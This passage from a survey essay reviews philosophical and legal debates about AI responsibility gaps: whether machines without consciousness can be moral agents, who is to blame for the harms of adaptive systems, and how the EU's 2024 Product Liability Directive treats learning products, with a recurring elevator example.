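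Stahl admits that such sanctions would ultimately fall on people, including the managers, shareholders and vendor, and he insists that quasi-responsibility must not become a general excuse for humans. This raises the question of what the new concept adds, since aviation authorities already ground a type of aircraft after a crash without holding the aircraft responsible. But they do so before anyone has established who was at fault, and the best case for Stahl's idea is probably that it also lets people act against a harmful system while the question of blame is still open. It doesn't answer that question, and a company that would prefer nobody to ask it may welcome sanctions against its software.

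### Does moral agency require consciousness?

Johnson saw freedom as the obstacle to machine agency. Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, also published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, thought the obstacle was consciousness, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. On the standard account, he says, a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong includes having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in plain cases. For example, someone who knows that killing is wrong must also be able to see that this rule forbids setting fire to a person.

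Himma argues that everything on this list presupposes consciousness, though the list doesn't include it. His most intuitive reason is that accountability involves praise and punishment, which make sense only as responses to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. Whether computers can be moral agents therefore depends on whether they can be conscious, which he leaves open. His conclusion is more cautious than Johnson's and fits its premises better.

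Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, published in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, argues the opposite. She asks the reader to imagine a team that can give a robot any sophisticated ability except consciousness, and she goes through four capacities that the robot would need:

- **Action.** An agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions, and these need not feel like anything. A traveller who takes her passport to Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country without having any experience of believing it.
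- **Moral concepts.** The robot could not know what pain feels like. It could still know that people try to avoid pain, what causes it and why it is wrong to inflict it, and Semler thinks that this is enough for it to have moral obligations.
- **Responsiveness to reasons.** Suppose that the quick way home would injure a bystander and the slow way would injure nobody. The robot has to notice the injury, count it as a reason against the quick way, and choose differently because of it. Feelings help people to do this, but they also mislead people.
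- **Moral understanding.** The robot must be able to explain why an act is wrong and to carry the explanation over to new cases. People can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus although they have no idea what it is like to be one.

The last of these is the most doubtful. Véliz (2021) argued in *Moral zombies* that algorithms are not moral agents, and that an agent must have felt some pleasure and pain, though not every kind, to understand what it does to others. People who think about octopuses have felt pain themselves and may be drawing on that experience. Semler concedes that all her examples involve conscious people and that nothing in existence has moral understanding without consciousness. She claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who say consciousness is necessary, and that claim seems fair.

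Semler also answers Himma's point about pride and shame. If the purpose of praise is to make someone happy, praising a robot that cannot be happy is pointless, but the robot may still deserve the praise. Similarly, we blame the dead, who can no longer feel ashamed. The comparison isn't perfect, because the dead, unlike the robot, could once feel shame. She accepts that her argument will not persuade philosophers who put emotions at the centre of responsibility.

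Semler's argument has less force against Johnson, whom she lists among those who seem to assume that moral agency requires consciousness. Johnson does require mental states, but holds that the intending to act comes from freedom. Semler treats an intention more like a plan, which a machine could presumably have. If compatibilists are right about freedom, such a plan may be all that an intending to act requires, in which case Johnson's main objection to machine agency fails. If they are wrong, a robot could have all four of Semler's capacities and still not be a moral agent.

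If consciousness is necessary for being a moral patient, as many people think, Semler's robot would be an agent to which nobody owed anything. A 2012 symposium, *The Machine Question*, had considered machines both as agents and as patients, and two papers in *Ethics and Information Technology* returned to patients in 2018. In *The other question*, David Gunkel distinguished whether robots can have rights from whether they should. He proposed basing the answer on how people relate to a robot rather than on its inner properties. Bryson (2018), in *Patiency is not a virtue*, argued that no discovery about robots could settle the matter, because societies design their machines and also keep remaking their ethics. On her view, people have to decide whether to build machines to which they would have obligations, and she thought they should not. She said that moral agency, too, is something societies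 decide rather than discover. If so, Johnson's practical argument, about the danger of losing sight of designers and users, would matter more than Johnson's argument about freedom.

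## Does the gap exist, and does it matter?

If no existing machine can deserve blame, then either people are to blame for what machines do, as Johnson thought, or sometimes nobody is, as Matthias thought. Later authors disagree about whether a machine's unpredictability excuses anyone and, if it sometimes does, whether that is bad.

### An agent that rewrites itself

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf asked whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it, a question close to Matthias's. They used Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction to compare the user's view of an agent (LoA1) with the designer's view (LoA2).

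A user sees how the agent behaves, while the designer also sees the table that controls it. We can picture this table as a list of what the agent does in each situation. A ticket machine has an unmodifiable table, since the same coins always buy the same ticket. An agent with a modifiable table can change some of the entries, and one with a fully modifiable table can change all of them.

An agent with an unmodifiable table might seem to its user to make decisions. To its designer, it is clearly different from a human being, so the three authors conclude that it is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility. They then consider an agent with a fully modifiable table that meets every condition Floridi and Sanders set for moral agency. They credit it with "learning*" and "intentionality*", apparently using the asterisks to avoid assuming that these are the same as in humans.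 They hold that the designer of even this agent keeps "strong moral responsibility".

The change from "full" to "strong" matters because a designer who wrote every entry in the table is responsible for all of them, but if the agent has since rewritten them all, she is responsible only for the risk she took in releasing it. The makers of Johnson's worm program are responsible in the same limited way. That risk may have been reasonable.

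### Blameless, or indirectly someone's fault

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argued in *The risks of autonomous machines*, published in *Synthese*, that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, some of the harms that autonomous machines cause are blameless, so no blame is missing, and the others are indirectly the fault of designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators.

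Veluwenkamp and Hindriks extended their argument in *Artificial agents* (2024) by comparing two drivers. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is to blame because he could have prevented the crash while he was still sober. A careful, sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes is not to blame, however terrible the result. Someone other than the driver can also be indirectly to blame. If a saboteur damages your car and this makes you crash, the saboteur is at fault. Likewise, a negligent engineer can be to blame for a self-driving car's accident even though she was nowhere near it. Losing control of a machine therefore excuses only people who behaved properly while they still had control.

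They also argue that the very idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent:

1. In a responsibility gap, blame is fitting, but there is nobody we can blame.
2. If blame is fitting, we have a reason to blame somebody.
3. We can have a reason to do something only if we are able to do it.
4. So if blame is fitting, there is somebody we can blame, which contradicts the first step.

This works only if a gap requires that blame really is fitting. Matthias can say that blame merely seems called for, and it can seem so even when it is impossible. On that view, the gap is a conflict between our rules for assigning responsibility and our sense of justice, which is roughly how he described it.

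Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that blame seems called for because people imagine a human in the machine's place. Robert Sparrow, for example, who opposed autonomous weapons in a 2007 paper, pointed out that a human who did what such a weapon might do would face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this kind of comparison "the anthropomorphic mistake", because a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child. If a toddler pushes a flowerpot off a balcony, nobody thinks the toddler should get the blame an adult would get, though people do ask where the parents were.

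They see the real problem as a control gap, a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it ought to have or imitate. On their view, an agent has a control gap if it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its type. The limit may be stricter for machines, because we forgive some flaws in people as part of being human. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close control gaps, and can do so before anyone gets hurt. But they first have to know how much risk is acceptable, and Matthias needed the same standard when he dismissed statistical prediction in a footnote.

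### A small fault and a large harm

Matthias's best reply is that indirect blame may be much lighter than seems appropriate for the harm. Suppose an engineer skips an afternoon of routine tests, and a self-driving car later kills a family of three because of a fault the tests would have found. She is indirectly to blame, but only for skipping the tests, and that seems too little blame for three deaths.

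In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2016), Danaher called this the attenuation problem. He added that large teams make it worse by spreading already light blame over many people, none of whom controls the finished robot. Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) defines a gap as existing when the leading theories of responsibility let us assign less of it than our firm intuitions demand. Finding an engineer who is indirectly to blame does not close such a gap. In a footnote, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that one could define gaps by degree, but they argue mainly against the all-or-nothing version.

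This reply has limits, though, because learning machines did not create the mismatch. A driver who glances at her phone usually harms no one but occasionally kills a child, and her fault is the same either way. The size of a harm can also be a poor guide to how much blame is due. Da Silva agrees that a storm leaves no responsibility gap if everyone took reasonable precautions, even when someone who has lost a home wants a person to hold responsible. So Matthias can defend the more modest claim that learning machines will make an old kind of mismatch more common.

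### The wish to punish

Danaher thought the unmet demand for blame could cause trouble even if it was unjustified. When an agent does harm, he argued, people look for somebody who deserves to suffer for it. He expected robots to do more harm as they take on more work, and mentioned one that killed a worker in a German car factory in 2015. But robots lack the mental capacities that punishment presupposes, and their makers usually neither intend the harm nor act recklessly. People will then want retribution when nobody deserves it, which Danaher called the retribution gap.

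His evidence that people want to punish wrongdoers is fairly strong. Every known society punishes people, and in experiments people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. The psychologists Carlsmith and Darley found that people base punishments on how blameworthy the offender is, even when they say they favour deterrence. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer, not just their companies to be fined.

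Most of this concerns harm done by humans, and people might direct the wish to punish at the robot instead. Danaher discusses a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds, which found that people held a delivery robot more responsible the more autonomous it was, and less responsible if it explained what it was doing. He doubts that this closes the gap, since a robot's explanations don't affect whether it deserves punishment. He also warns that companies might design robots to attract blame that the companies deserve.

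Danaher admits that a strict retributivist, who cares only that people get what they deserve, has no reason to object, since no guilty person escapes punishment. One of his main worries is scapegoating, where people punish someone who doesn't deserve it because they want to punish somebody. The gap he describes is therefore between people's desire to punish and what anyone deserves. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could accept this and still deny that any responsibility is missing.

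### When gaps occur and why they would matter

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, also in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Königs (2022) asks those who worry about gaps to say when they occur. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to foresee or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, however unpredictable the vehicle was. Gaps therefore cannot occur where people were careless or malicious. He then asks what conduct would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but not with an autonomous one.

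Testing may explain why a maker could be to blame for a fault in an ordinary machine but not for the same fault in an adaptive one. If an ordinary elevator leaves people waiting for half an hour every Monday, standard tests would have revealed the fault, so a maker who ran them and sold the elevator anyway was careless. An adaptive elevator could pass the same tests and develop the fault a year later, which would give its maker a good excuse. But that maker took proper care, and most people would call the result an accident.

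Königs also asks why gaps would matter if they did occur. A common worry is that they would weaken people's incentives to be careful. He replies that, since gaps never cover carelessness, we can still justly blame careless people, make them pay and punish them. This reply depends on how much fault punishment requires. Danaher does not think ordinary negligence is enough for retributive blame, so on his view a merely negligent engineer might already fall into the retribution gap. Königs also assumes that a machine's autonomy cancels responsibility entirely rather than just reducing it. If autonomy only reduces responsibility, an engineer might face at most light blame for a fault that could kill people, and that may not make her careful enough.

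Sparrow also objected that killing people in war is disrespectful unless someone can answer for their deaths. Königs replies that convention partly determines what counts as respect, and that an army could show it in other ways, such as monuments or a minute of silence. He thinks saving even one life matters more than expressing respect. He is probably right, but a dead civilian's family may want to know who decided to use the weapon and why, which they would not learn from a monument.

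Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replied that nobody can accept that responsibility gaps exist and deny that they are a problem, just as it makes no sense to speak of a calamity that bothers nobody. But Königs had defined a gap as an absence of responsibility caused by a machine's autonomy, whether or not anyone minds, and had written that if being problematic were part of the definition, he would simply say that gaps do not exist. Champagne quotes this and says he would count such a change as progress, so this part of the dispute is largely about how to define "gap".

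Champagne's more substantial argument is that engineers cannot foresee and limit what a truly autonomous robot does, so asking them to take more care is pointless. But he means autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, and he says nobody has yet built robots that make their own decisions. The argument therefore doesn't apply to today's machines, whose makers can test them, restrict what they do or decline to sell them. Champagne himself recommends making companies accept the consequences before they release an autonomous robot, which assumes they have control at that point.

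### Four gaps under one name

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, argued that people use the term for at least four different problems:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for a harm. A car with automated driving might crash in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their actions to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
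- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because it bases its decisions on a private company's software.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system do not recognise or carry out their duty to prevent harm. Some engineers, for example, think only about the technical benefits.

These problems can occur separately. An engineer might fully explain a crash that was nobody's fault, and a minister might refuse to explain a decision for which she was plainly to blame. The dead civilian's family could face both a culpability gap and a public accountability gap, and Königs's reply addresses only the first.

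Scholars disagree about which kind Matthias meant. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say he was writing about culpability, while Danaher thinks he was more concerned with who would pay. Matthias invited both readings by mostly treating moral and legal responsibility together. Da Silva objects to using one name for all four problems, because a solution to one may do nothing for another. Software that explains its decisions could help a citizen get an answer from a public body without making it fitting to blame anyone.

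People who disagree about the gap may also disagree about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, distinguish two theories. On the first, people are responsible because of facts about them, such as how much control they had, and blame is appropriate only if it fits those facts. On the second, which goes back to P.F. Strawson, our practices of blaming and resenting come first, and being responsible means being a fitting target of those reactions. All the writers Oimann and Tollon found who believed in the gap assumed the first theory. This makes sense, because on the second theory a change in our practices could close a gap. But they looked at only seven authors, so this is at most a hint about the wider debate.

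### New concepts and new rules

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025), published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, proposed that philosophers replace the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap exists when it is difficult to find out who is to blame. If someone changed the elevator's settings and the building has lost its records, that person may be at fault, but no one can tell who it was. A control misalignment is a mismatch in who or what has control. An example might be an elevator that only a distant technician can override, when the caretaker hears the complaints.

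Both concepts are useful because they suggest what to do. People can keep better records and give the caretaker a switch. But neither concept describes the case that worried Matthias, in which we know everything that happened and still find nobody to blame. Only people who agree with Matthias that such cases are more than accidents still need the old concept.

*Closing the Responsibility Gap*, published in the same journal in December 2025, recommends that when nobody seems responsible for a harm, responsibility should go mainly to people who had "prerequisite control" (roughly, control over what had to happen before the harm could occur) and who expected to benefit personally. In the elevator case, these would probably be the manufacturer and the building's owner. The passengers also expected to benefit, but they had no say in how the elevator worked. *Responsibility Before Freedom*, a paper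 from the 2023 CEPE conference, focuses on the user instead. It argues that machines cannot have a right to act freely because they cannot respect the same right in others, so a user who sends a machine out lends it her own right to act.

Expected benefit, like the profit principle that Marino and Tamburrini cited, seems a fair way to decide who should pay or put things right. But it is a poor way to assign blame, because expecting a profit does not make a careful manufacturer guilty. A rule that gives someone a duty from now on can't make her past conduct worse.

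### Compensation without fault

Danaher accepted that liability without fault, or a public insurance fund, could close the gap in compensation. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes businesses liable for damage that defective products cause to people, and the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December in May.

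A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The European Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, lists "any ability to continue to learn after deployment" among the factors for judging this. The final directive keeps this factor and adds the ability to acquire new features. The manufacturer in Matthias's account offered learning after sale as an excuse, but a court applying the directive must consider it when deciding whether the product was defective.

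Suppose the robot pet from Matthias's paper gallops into a child and breaks her arm. If a court finds the robot defective, the manufacturer may have to compensate her even if its engineers did nothing wrong. That payment would not establish whether anyone was to blame. The executive left waiting on the 34th floor gets nothing under the product liability directive, because the elevator was slow but not unsafe.

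### The elevator under each view

Most of these authors do not discuss the elevator, so the table applies their views to it.

| View | Who is to blame for the half-hour wait? | What else matters? |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody | Someone seems to owe the executive an answer |
| *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* | The designer remains strongly responsible | Whether letting the elevator change itself was reasonable |
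| Hindriks and Veluwenkamp | Nobody if the risk was acceptable, otherwise the maker or another person behind it | Reducing the risk beforehand |
| Danaher | Nobody deserves punishment | The executive may look for a scapegoat |
| Königs | Anyone who was careless, otherwise perhaps nobody | Little, if everyone took care |
| Champagne | Nobody, if the elevator truly decided for itself | This would be a problem by definition |
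| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Perhaps nobody | Who must explain the wait, and who should have prevented it |
| Veluwenkamp | Possibly someone we cannot identify | Whether the right people had control |
| *Closing the Responsibility Gap* | Responsibility goes mainly to the maker and the owner | Who had earlier control and expected to benefit |
| European Union directive | It does not assign blame | It gives no compensation, since the elevator was slow but safe |
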